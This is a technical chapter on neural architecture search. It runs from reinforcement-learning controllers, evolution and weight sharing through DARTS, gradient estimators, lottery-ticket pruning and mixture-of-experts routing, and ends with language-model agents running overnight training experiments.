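A program can take over the loop of proposing a design, training it and comparing its score with those of earlier designs. People still have to supply a set of designs it may propose, a rule for choosing which to try next, and a way of scoring candidates that takes less compute than training each one fully. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) calls these the search space, the search strategy and the performance estimation strategy.

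### Search spaces and cheap scores

A search can only find designs in its search space, and even a huge space can hold little variety. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, searched for convolutional networks to classify CIFAR-10 images. Each layer's filters (windows of weights) could be 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels high and 1, 3, 5 or 7 wide, and there could be 24, 36, 48 or 64 of them, which makes 64 options per layer. Each layer could also take input from any earlier layer. A 15-layer network has 105 pairs of layers that may or may not be connected, so the space holds $64^{15} \times 2^{105}$, or about $5 \times 10^{58}$, networks of that depth, all of them stacks of convolutions.

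Many later searches cover only a small building block, called a cell, and people decide how to stack the copies. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) searches for two kinds of cell, one of which shrinks the picture. Five steps make up each cell. Each step takes two earlier outputs, applies one of eight operations to each and adds the results. This gives about 560 trillion possible designs for one cell and $3 \times 10^{29}$ for both, counting some duplicates. Real and colleagues set the number of cells and filters by hand.

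They also saved compute by scoring small versions of each network after 25 passes through the data. They then enlarged the best ones and trained them for 600 passes. This works only if the small, briefly trained networks rank in roughly the same order as the large ones.

### A controller trained by reinforcement learning

Zoph and Le treated an architecture as a sequence of choices and trained a second network, a small LSTM called the controller, to produce such sequences. The controller assigned a probability to each possible height for the first window, drew one according to those probabilities, used it as the next input, and continued until it had specified every layer. A program then built that network, trained it for 50 passes through the training data, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images kept out of training. The controller's reward was the cube of this accuracy, which widens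 the gap between 90% and 92% from 0.02 to about 0.05.

Accuracy has no slope with respect to a choice of window height, but the controller's probabilities do vary smoothly with its own weights $\theta$. A method called REINFORCE makes use of this. After a batch of $m$ networks, it moves the controller's weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta} \log P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\,(R_k - b)$$

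Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ choices that define network $k$, $R_k$ is that network's reward, and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. All of a network's choices become more likely if it does better than average and less likely if it does worse. The rule doesn't separate the choices that helped from those that didn't, so the controller needs many networks before the good choices stand out.

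Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives the duration as two weeks, but another survey, *AutoML* (2019), gives 28 days, so the search used somewhere between 11,000 and 22,000 GPU-days.

The best 15-layer network got 5.50% of the test images wrong. When Zoph and Le also let the controller choose how far the window moves at each step, the larger search space led to a worse result, 6.01%. They then allowed pooling at two fixed depths and had the controller design blocks of three layers, which lowered the error to 4.47%. Finally, they added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which increased the network from 7.1 to 37.4 million weights and cut the error to 3.65%. With this much human help, the controller came close to the best hand-designed networks in their comparison, which had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%.

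### Evolution that discards the oldest candidates

Real and colleagues replaced the controller with a simpler rule:

1. Train 100 random architectures, which form the population.
2. Draw 25 from the population at random and make the most accurate one the parent.
3. Copy the parent's architecture with one random change, which either swaps an operation or redirects one of its inputs. (One time in 20, leave it unchanged.)
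4. Train the new network and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest network, however good it is, and go back to step 2.

The best of the 100 networks has about a 22% chance of being in any one draw, so it produces many offspring without crowding out the rest. The more common rule removes the worst network in the draw, which could let a network that scored well through a lucky training run remain a parent for the whole search. If the search always removes the oldest network instead, a design can last only if its descendants also score well after training from scratch.

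Real and colleagues ran five searches with evolution, five with a controller and five with random search, which draws every network independently and keeps the best. All used the same search space and training code, and each trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. Evolution found accurate networks soonest, but by the end the controller had reached similar accuracy, and both were ahead of random search. The evolved networks also needed fewer operations than the controller's. Real and colleagues enlarged one evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, which then reached a record 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

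### One set of weights for every candidate

Most of the computation in these searches goes into training each candidate, whose weights are then thrown away. Weight sharing avoids this by training one large network that contains every option at every position. Bender, Kindermans and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search*, added the outputs of all the options together during training. To score a candidate, they switched off the options it didn't use and measured the accuracy of the remaining network without further training. With three options at each of 12 positions, there are 531,441 candidates, but the large network contains only 36 operations.

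Bender and colleagues scored about 20,000 candidates this way in around 80 GPU-hours, not counting the training of the large network. Real and colleagues had needed about 75,600 GPU-hours on older chips to train the same number separately. ENAS, which combines weight sharing with a controller, took about 10 hours on one GPU. *AutoML* describes this as nearly 1,000 times faster than Zoph and Le's search, but the survey's figures imply that ENAS used over 50,000 times fewer GPU-hours.

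Weight sharing reduces computation but makes the scores less accurate. In the nested problem, the search scores each architecture $a$ with the weights $w^*(a)$ that training would give it. With weight sharing, it scores them all with the same weights, which are a compromise between the candidates. Bender and colleagues found that networks scored from 30% to 90% with shared weights, but between 92.0% and 94.5% when trained alone. They suggest that the large network comes to rely on its most useful operations, so switching one of these off ruins its predictions, whereas a network trained without that operation would have learned to work without it.

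Such scores can still put candidates in the right order if the operations the large network relies on are also the ones that help a network trained alone. Bender and colleagues encouraged this by switching off random parts of the large network during training. When they switched off too few, most candidates scored very badly, and the top scorers were not always the best. When they switched off too many, the scores bunched between 66% and 78%. When they raised the rate during training, candidates with higher shared scores nearly always did better on average when trained alone. But the differences among good candidates were small. Those with shared scores of 80% to 85% averaged about 94.1% after a short training run alone, and those with 90% or more averaged about 94.4%.

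*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) found much worse rankings. It measured them with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For a set of small convolutional networks, tau between the shared-weight ranking and the true one was 0.195, so shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. For 32 recurrent designs, tau was −0.004, no better than guessing. The ranking also got worse as more networks shared the weights. Tau was 0.441 for the smallest cells, where the fewest networks shared them.

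The two studies trained the shared weights differently. Yu and colleagues also ranked ordinary candidates against each other, while Bender and colleagues sampled candidates across the whole range of scores, which makes a trend easier to see. Shared weights seem good enough to rule out poor designs if they are trained carefully, but unreliable for choosing among good ones.

### Random search catches up

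If the scores are unreliable, even a clever search strategy has little useful information to guide it. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared published searches with random search plus early stopping, which trains many random networks for one pass through the data, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and so on. In two GPU-days, this method tried more than 300 recurrent designs on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. The best had a perplexity of 56.4, compared with the published 56.3 for ENAS. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error of 2.85% and ENAS 2.89%. Random search had looked weaker in earlier papers because they tried very few random networks, and the ENAS paper tried only one.

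DARTS, the gradient-based search of Liu and colleagues, was still ahead on Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 55.7. Li and Talwalkar then combined random search with weight sharing and got 55.5, but a repeat with new seeds got 56.5, so chance could account for differences of this size. Their comparison also includes two LSTMs designed by people. An ordinary one with carefully tuned settings reached 56.3, the same as ENAS, and one with a more flexible output layer reached 54.4, better than any of the searched designs. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers on new search methods supplied all the code, seeds and settings needed to reproduce its results exactly.

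Yu and colleagues compared the search methods with an even weaker baseline, a single random network chosen without any search. They ran each method ten times and trained every chosen network in the same way. NAO, the third method in the table, predicts how well a design will perform. Lower perplexity is better.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 | 96.79 |
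| DARTS | 60.61 | 96.62 |
| NAO | 61.99 | 96.86 |
| One random network | 60.13 | 96.44 |

None of the searches was significantly better than a random pick on text. ENAS and NAO were significantly better than a random pick on images, but by less than half a point.

A random network can do this well only if the people who wrote the search space had already left out most of the bad designs. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the random networks had a standard deviation of 0.19 points. If accuracy is normally distributed, a perfect search over 1,000 networks would on average find one only about 0.6 points better than a random network. Much of the improvement that papers credited to their search algorithms came from choices people had made beforehand, such as which operations to allow and how to stack the cells. Language models can now make some of these choices. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*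 (2026), a language model writes a design with open slots, and a conventional search fills them.

### The case for search

Supporters of automated search can reply that the designs in these experiments differed little in accuracy and that the scores used to compare them were nearly useless. Tabulated benchmarks allow a better test. For NAS-Bench-101, researchers trained 423,624 small convolutional networks and published their accuracies, so a search can look up a network's true score instead of training it. The designs also differ much more in accuracy, with an average of 90.93%, a standard deviation of 5.84 points, and a maximum of 95.06%.

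With shared weights, the best network from ten runs of ENAS ranked 96,939th in the table, and ten random picks would have a 93% chance of including a better one. When Yu and colleagues gave ENAS the true accuracies to learn from, its best network ranked 4,610th, and that chance fell to 10%. The same change improved NAO's best network from 19,552nd to 3,543rd. The search strategies could therefore find good designs when the accuracies they learned from were reliable.

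This comparison favors ENAS and NAO, because they learned from the true scores of many other networks, while random search got only ten picks. The experiment by Real and colleagues is fairer because all three strategies trained 20,000 networks, and random search still came last. Zoph and Le also found that their controller beat random search when designing recurrent layers. But getting reliable scores is what makes a search take so much computation. A table avoids that computation only for the designs in it, and NAS-Bench-101 covers three operations and one image dataset.

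Search can also make a network smaller without making it less accurate. Bender and colleagues looked for the smallest networks whose shared score passed a threshold. At one width, these networks averaged 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5.0 million weights, while random networks averaged 95.6% with 6.7 million. The large network, trained with every option switched on, also reached 96.0%, but with 18.5 million weights.

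### Searching inside a trained language model

Companies now use architecture search on language models mostly to make them faster or smaller. Training thousands of large models from scratch isn't feasible, so NVIDIA has often started from a trained model and searched for ways to replace its parts with ones that need less compute.

Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Puzzle* with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. For each layer, they considered six versions of the attention part and nine of the fully connected part, including smaller versions, a single linear step and removing the part entirely. This gives 54 combinations per layer and about $10^{138}$ possible models. They trained each replacement separately to imitate the part it would replace, so the work grew with the 15 parts per layer instead of the 54 combinations. They then scored the parts and used integer programming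 to choose a combination for each layer within limits on memory and speed. Integer programming can rule out huge groups of combinations without trying them.

Parts that work well separately may not work well together, because each learned from the original model's outputs, and small errors can build up from layer to layer. Bercovich and colleagues therefore finished by training the assembled model to imitate the original. This training used at most 45 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 15 trillion used for the original. The resulting 51-billion-weight model fits on a single NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU and generates text 2.17 times as fast as the original while retaining 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. Many of its layers have reduced attention or none, an irregular pattern that a person would be unlikely to try.

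Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 attention layers. They froze the fully connected weights and searched for the best way to replace most of the attention with linear layers, whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text. To decide which attention layers to keep, they trained a weight-sharing network with both full and linear attention in every layer. There are only 378 ways to choose two layers that keep full attention. They then compared existing linear layers, designed a new one themselves, and tried nine combinations of sizes. The table shows the accuracy after each step and the H100 GPU time it took.

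| Step | MMLU | Mathematics | Retrieval | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 52.8 | 26.5 | 62.6 | |
| Learned placement of full attention | 55.8 | 31.2 | 66.6 | 808 |
| Best existing linear layer | 55.6 | 32.3 | 69.3 | 3,120 |
| New linear layer, designed by people | 56.3 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 624 |
| Searched sizes | 58.1 | 34.9 | 70.4 | 5,616 |

The placement step gave the largest gain on every test but used only 8% of the search's compute. The last step chose sizes that give the model more weights at the same speed, so some of its gain may come from the extra weights. Gu and colleagues used MMLU and retrieval scores to guide the placement in their final model, so the improvement in mathematics is better evidence than the gains on those tests that the placement is good in general.

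They found that their learned placement clearly beat even spacing. Merrill and colleagues found that even spacing works well, but they trained their hybrids from scratch, so any layer could learn to do the recall. In an already trained model, a few particular layers do most of the recall, so removing them does more harm.

The four steps took 10,168 GPU-hours, or about 424 GPU-days, which is more than the 8,160 GPU-hours needed to train the final 2-billion-weight model. With 256,000 tokens of text, that model generates 53.6 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B. Nearly all of this speedup comes from keeping only two full-attention layers. Qwen3-1.7B has 28, and each stores four times as much per token, so the speedup can be at most 56 times. The search mainly helped by preventing a loss of accuracy. The model was about 12 times as fast as its own parent at 64,000 tokens. It also scored 59.6 on MMLU,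 while the parent scored 56.7 after Gu and colleagues trained it further on the same data.

Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and other small devices, reached a different design. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a search that accounted for speed and peak memory on the target hardware. The resulting design uses gated short convolutions in most layers and attention in a few, and linear attention proved unnecessary. Both companies kept a little attention, but the best efficient layer to combine with it seems to depend on the hardware and the options in the search space.

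*Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that a small model found by search was over 1.21% more accurate on commonsense questions than every baseline with 500 million weights. This gain is useful but much smaller than the speed gains from the other searches.

In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA cut a model from 120 billion weights to 74 billion to fit a memory limit. It calculated how many weights would fit based on how compactly they would be stored and how the model would be used. A component called a router learns which parts to keep while the smaller model learns to imitate the original. *DASH* (2026) also uses gradient descent, in this case to choose which layers keep full attention, and takes minutes on a single GPU.

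## Making a discrete choice continuous

Relaxation lets an architecture search use gradient descent instead of testing designs one at a time. During the search, the network runs all the options at once and blends their outputs, and gradient descent adjusts the blend. At the end, the search has to turn the blend into a single choice.

### The mixture

A choice between operations is the same as a weighted sum in which one operation has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. DARTS also allows the values in between. Liu and colleagues give each operation $o$ on a connection an adjustable number $\alpha_o$, and the connection outputs

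$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} p_o\, o(x) \quad \text{where} \quad p_o = \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}$$

The formula for $p_o$ is the same softmax that attention layers use. The output now has a slope with respect to each alpha:

$$\frac{\partial \bar{o}(x)}{\partial \alpha_o} = p_o\,\big(o(x) - \bar{o}(x)\big)$$

Raising an operation's alpha therefore moves the connection's output towards that operation's output. Backpropagation multiplies the slope of the connection's output with respect to alpha by the slope of the loss with respect to that output, so an operation gains weight if moving the blend towards it would lower the loss.

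Suppose a connection has two operations with alphas of 0 and 0.7. Since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{0.7} \approx 2.01$, their weights are about 0.33 and 0.67. If the operations output 1 and 4, the mixture outputs about 3.0.

### Updating weights and alphas in turn

The alphas take the place of the architecture $a$ in the nested problem, but training the network to the end after every small change to them would take far too long. DARTS instead alternates between one step on the alphas, using validation data, and one step on the weights, using training data. For the alpha step, it estimates the trained weights with a single step of gradient descent:

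$$w^*(\alpha) \approx w - \xi\, \nabla_w L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

Here $\xi$ is the size of the step. Setting it to zero saves computation but ignores how the weights would respond to a change in the architecture.

A toy problem from Liu and colleagues shows the effect of $\xi$. The training loss is $(w - a)^2$ and the validation loss is $aw - 2a + 1$. With $\xi = 0$, the slope of the validation loss with respect to $a$ is $w - 2$. Training keeps pulling $w$ towards $a$, so the search settles at $a = w = 2$, where the validation loss is 1. With $\xi = 0.5$, the estimated weight is $w - 0.5 \times 2(w - a) = a$, which is exactly the trained weight. The slope becomes $2a - 2$, and the search settles at the best architecture, $a = 1$, where the validation loss is 0. One step won't usually find the trained weights of a real network, and Liu and colleagues knew of no proof that their procedure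 converges.

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues got an error of 2.76% with the one-step estimate, in a search that took 4 GPU-days, and 3.00% with $\xi = 0$, in 1.5 GPU-days. When they fitted the alphas and the weights to the same data, the error was 3.56% if they updated both together and 4.16% if they alternated between them. Both were worse than the 3.29% they got from random search, so a relaxed search still needs separate validation data.

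### What rounding loses

After the search, each node in a DARTS image cell keeps its two strongest incoming operations, which must come from different earlier nodes. The "zero" operation is excluded because its weight carries little information. The weight only shrinks the node's output, and a normalisation step undoes that. Liu and colleagues then trained the rounded network from scratch.

In the example with outputs of 1 and 4, suppose the correct output is 3. The mixture has almost no error. Rounding keeps the operation with the larger weight, which outputs 4, and the squared error rises to 1.

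Retraining can close some of this gap, since the remaining operation may learn to output 3. But it can't help if rounding has picked the wrong operation. For example, if a third operation outputs 2.5, its squared error of 0.25 is the lowest of the three. With equal weights the mixture also outputs 2.5, which is too low, so gradient descent raises the alpha of the operation that outputs 4 and lowers the alpha of the one that outputs 1. The third operation's alpha doesn't change at first, then falls slightly as the mixture's output rises. When the mixture reaches 3, the operation that outputs 4 has the largest weight, so rounding picks it, even though its squared error is four times that of the third operation. A large alpha shows that an operation was useful for correcting the others, but it may be a poor choice alone.

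### Collapse towards skip connections

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on four small search spaces and three image datasets. One space offered only a convolution and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere, which left the network with few weights to train. Another space offered a convolution or random noise, and on CIFAR-10 DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in the main cell. The mixture's validation error kept falling while the networks obtained by rounding it and retraining got worse.

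Zela and colleagues traced the problem to the curvature of the validation loss. If the curvature at a minimum is $\lambda$, moving the alphas a short distance $d$ raises the loss by about $\lambda d^2 / 2$. Rounding moves them a long way, so it should raise the loss more where the curvature is high. Across 24 networks from one search space, the correlation between the largest curvature and the test error was 0.87. When the curvature was low, accuracy never dropped much after rounding.

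They therefore stopped the search when the curvature had risen by more than a third within five passes through the data. Stopping early lowered the average error for all 12 combinations of search space and dataset. In the space with noise, the error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.95% to 4.17%. Stronger regularisation during the search, which keeps the weights small, also kept the curvature low and usually helped more than stopping early.

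High curvature is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't always lead to a bad network, so it can't be the whole explanation. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) added random noise during the search. The curvature kept growing, but the resulting networks still had accuracies above 97.2% in two of the same spaces.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, argue that the mixture trains reasonably well but that the alphas shouldn't be read as a ranking. In the space with only convolutions and skip connections, the skip connection had the larger alpha on 12 of 14 connections. But on 7 of the 14, the network did better after they rounded to the convolution and trained it further.

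They attribute this to successive connections in the mixture refining the same estimate, much as residual layers do. When they randomly swapped connections in a trained mixture, its accuracy fell only from 88% to 81%. Randomly swapping layers in an ordinary convolutional network reduced its accuracy from 93% to 10%. The skip connection carries forward the blended estimate from earlier operations, while the convolution contributes only its own output, which is less accurate. Suppose their errors are independent, with variances of 1 for the skip connection and 4 for the convolution. The blend with the least error then gives the skip connection a weight of $4/(1+4) = 0.8$. This weight grows as training improves the estimate. Rounding then removes the convolutions, even though the estimate is good only because of them.

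### Repairs and how they fared

Ruochen Wang and colleagues kept the trained mixture and changed only the final choice of operations, which they made by ablation. For one connection at a time, they deleted each operation in turn and measured how much the validation accuracy dropped. They kept the operation whose deletion lowered accuracy the most, trained the mixture a little further and moved to the next connection.

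Another repair, DARTS−, adds an extra skip connection outside the mixture. According to *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)* (2025), this makes the candidate operations contribute more evenly. The table compares percent test errors on CIFAR-10. The DARTS− figures come from a comparison by Subbotko (2026) in *MIDAS*.

| Options on each connection | DARTS | Stronger regularisation | DARTS− | Choice by deletion | Choice by deletion, equal alphas |
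|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 3.84 | 2.78 | 2.68 | 3.50 | 2.86 |
| Convolution, skip | 4.85 | 3.31 | 2.63 | 2.79 | 2.59 |
| Convolution, skip, zero | 3.34 | 2.51 | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.52 |
| Convolution, noise | 7.20 | 3.56 | 2.86 | 2.64 | 2.58 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues kept all the alphas at zero, so gradient descent trained only the weights. In these four spaces, the results were as good as with learned alphas, or better. Without learned alphas, the method consists of weight sharing followed by a discrete test of each operation. In the original DARTS space, learned alphas seemed to help: the error was 2.61% with them and 2.87% without.

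The repairs mostly prevent serious failures. On NAS-Bench-201, a table of 15,625 networks with known accuracies, plain DARTS chose a network with 54.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best network in the table has 94.37% accuracy, and a repaired version called β-DARTS reached 94.36%. Plain DARTS already worked in the original DARTS space, where Subbotko lists its accuracy as 97.24% and those of repaired versions as between 97.19% and 97.51%. Plain DARTS is also sensitive to its search settings, and it averaged 88.95% on NAS-Bench-201 with those of MIDAS, Subbotko's own method.

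Subbotko notes that few people use these methods in practice. One reason may be that simpler searches do as well once the search space is good. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* compared random search, evolution and a gradient-based method called GDAS on six tasks, in search spaces written by a language model. Random search and evolution each gave the best result on three tasks, and GDAS on none.

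Gradient descent can also be combined with discrete jumps. *Traditional and Accelerated Gradient Descent for Neural Architecture Search* (García Trillos, Morales and Morales, 2020) places many "particles" on one network and on slightly modified versions of it. Gradient descent trains the weights of each version, and particles jump at random towards versions with lower loss, with a penalty for crowding. When a modified version has twice as many particles as the current network, it becomes the new starting point. Every candidate is a discrete network, so the method needs no rounding. However, it has to compare partly trained networks, and it searches only designs close to the current one. It reached a 4.06% error on CIFAR-10 after 12 hours on one GPU.

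### Estimating a slope from one sample

The weights $p_o$ can also serve as probabilities, with the network drawing one operation at random each time and running only that one. The search then minimises the average loss of discrete choices instead of the loss of their blend. In the two-operation example, the operation that outputs 4 has a loss of 1 and the one that outputs 1 has a loss of 4. The average loss at the current alphas is about 2.0, although the blend has almost no loss. The search should therefore raise the alpha of the operation that outputs 4 until the network draws it nearly every time.

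The exact slope of the average loss with respect to that alpha is $p_1 p_2 (1 - 4) = -0.67$. Computing it this way means running every operation, which is too slow in a large network, so people estimate it from the operation that was drawn.

A score-function estimate multiplies the loss by the slope of the logarithm of the drawn operation's probability. This is the REINFORCE rule that Zoph and Le used to train their controller. A straight-through estimate uses the drawn operation in the forward pass and then computes the slopes as if the network had used the mixture. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, explain that this amounts to treating the loss as a straight line between one option and another. ReinMax, a more accurate version, averages the slopes at both ends. In the example, the estimates are:

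| Estimate | If it draws the output 4 (67%) | If it draws the output 1 (33%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | 0.33 | −2.67 | −0.67 |
| Score function, with 2 subtracted from the loss | −0.33 | −1.34 | −0.67 |
| Straight-through | 1.33 | −2.66 | 0.01 |
| ReinMax | 1.00 | −4.01 | −0.67 |

The plain score function estimate is right on average but has the wrong sign in two draws out of three. In this example, subtracting a typical loss fixes the problem. In a network with thousands of simultaneous choices, the estimates are much noisier because every choice receives credit or blame for the same total loss.

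The straight-through estimate is biased. With a squared error, its average equals the slope of the mixture's loss. That loss is already near its minimum, so the estimate would leave the alphas where they are, even though always choosing the operation that outputs 4 would halve the average loss.

ReinMax has the right average in this example because averaging the two slopes is exact for a squared error, but its two values are furthest apart. Wang and Bui measured a similar effect in a small generative model with discrete internal codes, where the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.40 for ReinMax and 2.73 for straight-through. One of their variants reduces the noise but adds back some bias.

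The Gumbel-softmax method adds random numbers from the Gumbel distribution to the alphas. Picking the operation with the highest total then selects each operation $o$ with probability $p_o$. To obtain a slope, the method replaces this pick with a softmax of the totals divided by a temperature. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a single choice but makes the slopes noisier. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) shows this trade-off in simulations, where the bias from blending also builds up over time.

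People often combine Gumbel-softmax with the straight-through method, so that the forward pass makes a hard choice and the backward pass uses the soft one. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) proves that the resulting slopes can remain biased however low the temperature is, because the two passes use different values. *GeoMotionGPT* (2026) describes a model that turns human movement into a sequence of discrete codes. For this model, the bias did less harm than training with soft choices in both passes and then switching to hard ones. Without hard choices during training, its reconstruction loss on validation data rose from 0.36 to 0.99, and 323 of its 512 codes went unused.

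### Pruning and lottery tickets

Pruning involves a simpler choice: whether to keep or delete each connection in an existing network. The usual method trains the network, then deletes the weights closest to zero. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that the smaller network could have been trained alone from the beginning. Their lottery ticket hypothesis, as described in *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), is that a large, randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. The subnetwork has to start from its original random weights.

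To find such a "winning ticket", Frankle and Carbin trained the network, deleted a small share of the weights, reset the rest to their initial values and repeated the process. If each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, 19 rounds leave $0.8^{19}$, or about 1.4%, of the original weights. The ticket consists of both the structure left by the deletions and the initial values of the remaining weights.

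Arora and Teuscher (2025) explain in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* that in deeper networks this works only if the surviving weights are reset to their values from shortly after the start of training. Some of what makes the ticket trainable therefore comes from early training rather than the random start. The process is also slow. Pruning a 20-layer residual network to 1.44% of its weights took 3,058 passes through the CIFAR-10 data, and the accuracy was 80.9%.

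Faster methods choose which weights to delete at the start by estimating each weight's importance separately. Three of them reached between 62.6% and 70.2% at the same size. Shuffling their choices within each layer doesn't hurt their results, so the estimates seem to show how many connections each layer needs but little about which ones. They also don't account for how deleting one weight can change the importance of another.

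Arora and Teuscher instead relax all the choices at once. They freeze the weights, give each weight a probability of being kept, adjust these probabilities by gradient descent with Gumbel-softmax, and finally keep the most probable weights. This reached 80.3% accuracy after 320 passes. The gradients are unbiased only for the relaxed problem, although Arora and Teuscher call them unbiased without that qualification, and the final rounding still changes the network. The advantage over repeated pruning was clearest when very few weights remained: with 0.7% of the weights, their method reached 74.0% in 7.9 minutes, compared with 68.3% in 95.2 minutes for repeated pruning.

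Choosing connections can sometimes replace training the weights. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) recounts that a large residual network with random weights contained a subnetwork that matched a smaller trained network on ImageNet. An algorithm had learned which weights to keep, without changing their values.

The choice of which weights to use seems to matter less in language models that have already been trained. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a large enough random subset of a language model's weights suffices for further training by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Earlier work on image tasks had found that random subnetworks performed worse than carefully pruned ones. A pretrained model already has useful weights, so the result doesn't show that a random subset would be enough to train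 a model from scratch.

Lottery tickets have had more influence as an idea than as a way to save computation, because finding one generally means training the large network first. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) quotes Frankle's later view that people should no longer treat lottery tickets as a research area. Pruning also searches only within an existing network, so it can remove connections but can't turn a convolution into attention.

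### Expert routing

Many current language models make a discrete choice for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single large fully connected network with several small ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the $k$ with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by the scores. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) calls this top-$k$ rule the de facto strategy in modern language models. The model makes hard choices both in training and in use, so it needs no rounding step after training. The set of experts is fixed, and only the selection from it changes from token to token.

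The router is hard to train because a small change in its scores usually doesn't change which experts are chosen. The scores of the chosen experts do affect the output, so they have slopes, and *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) explains that the usual method therefore passes gradients only through those experts. Training can adjust how much each of them contributes, but it provides no direct evidence about whether another expert would have done better. In a version that rescales the chosen weights to add up to 1, a router that picks a single expert always gives it a weight of 1, so the router gets no gradient from the prediction loss.

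*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) looked for the effects of this in four trained models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. It compared the router's choice for each token with alternatives that use the same amount of computation. The routers chose well where the model was confident. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, better routes existed, but the router's scores didn't help identify them. Retraining only the last layer's router shifted two of the models' results on competition mathematics, so at least part of the problem seems to be the routing rather than the experts' abilities.

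One remedy is a straight-through estimate, which sends gradients to the scores of all the experts but is biased. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) draws a random set of $k$ experts and computes gradients from each expert's exact probability of being in the set. This is also a substitute for the true gradient. The paper reports strong results against competing methods and more varied use of the experts.

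Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, restore the missing part directly. If the router draws a set of experts $I$ with probability $\pi_\theta(I)$, the gradient of the average loss $L$ with respect to the router's weights $\theta$ is the average of

$$(L - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(I) + \nabla_\theta L$$

where $b$ is the average loss on the other examples in the batch. The term on the right adjusts the weighting of the chosen experts, as ordinary training does. The term on the left is a score-function estimate, which makes a set more likely if its loss was lower than usual. It removes the bias but is noisy, so Gong and colleagues multiply it by a number $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the noisy term disappears, and at $\lambda = 1$ the gradient is unbiased. Their best results came from values in between, where they accepted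 some bias in exchange for less noise. On an artificial task, their method picked the best option more than 20% more accurately than earlier ones, and it also improved text prediction in mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch.

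## Giving the search to language-model agents

A language-model agent can rewrite the program that defines and trains a network, run it, read the result and decide what to try next. DARTS, by contrast, chooses among operations that someone has already listed, and a router chooses among existing experts. The agent therefore automates more of graduate student descent than the earlier searches did, including thinking of what to change.

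### The five-minute loop

The best-known example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a small language model to improve overnight on a single GPU. Three files matter. One prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the network, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions in plain English, which a person writes and revises. The agent then repeats four steps:

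1. Edit the training file.
2. Train the model for exactly five minutes.
3. Read the validation score.
4. Keep the edit if the score improved, and otherwise undo it.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The score is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of held-out text, so lower is better. Measuring per byte keeps the comparison fair if the vocabulary changes, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions.

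The fixed time limit gives each design the same compute budget. A design that learns more from each step but runs at half the speed gets only half as many steps, so its score already reflects the slower speed. The drawback is that the winner depends on the GPU, as Karpathy points out. It also depends on the five-minute limit, so the search discards a design that would overtake the others in a longer run.

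Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these also sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. According to Latent Space, the agent found the changes on a model of depth 12, and they carried over to one of depth 24, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The changes included better scaling in the normalisation steps, missing regularisation that the agent added, and adjustments to attention, the optimiser and the initial weights.

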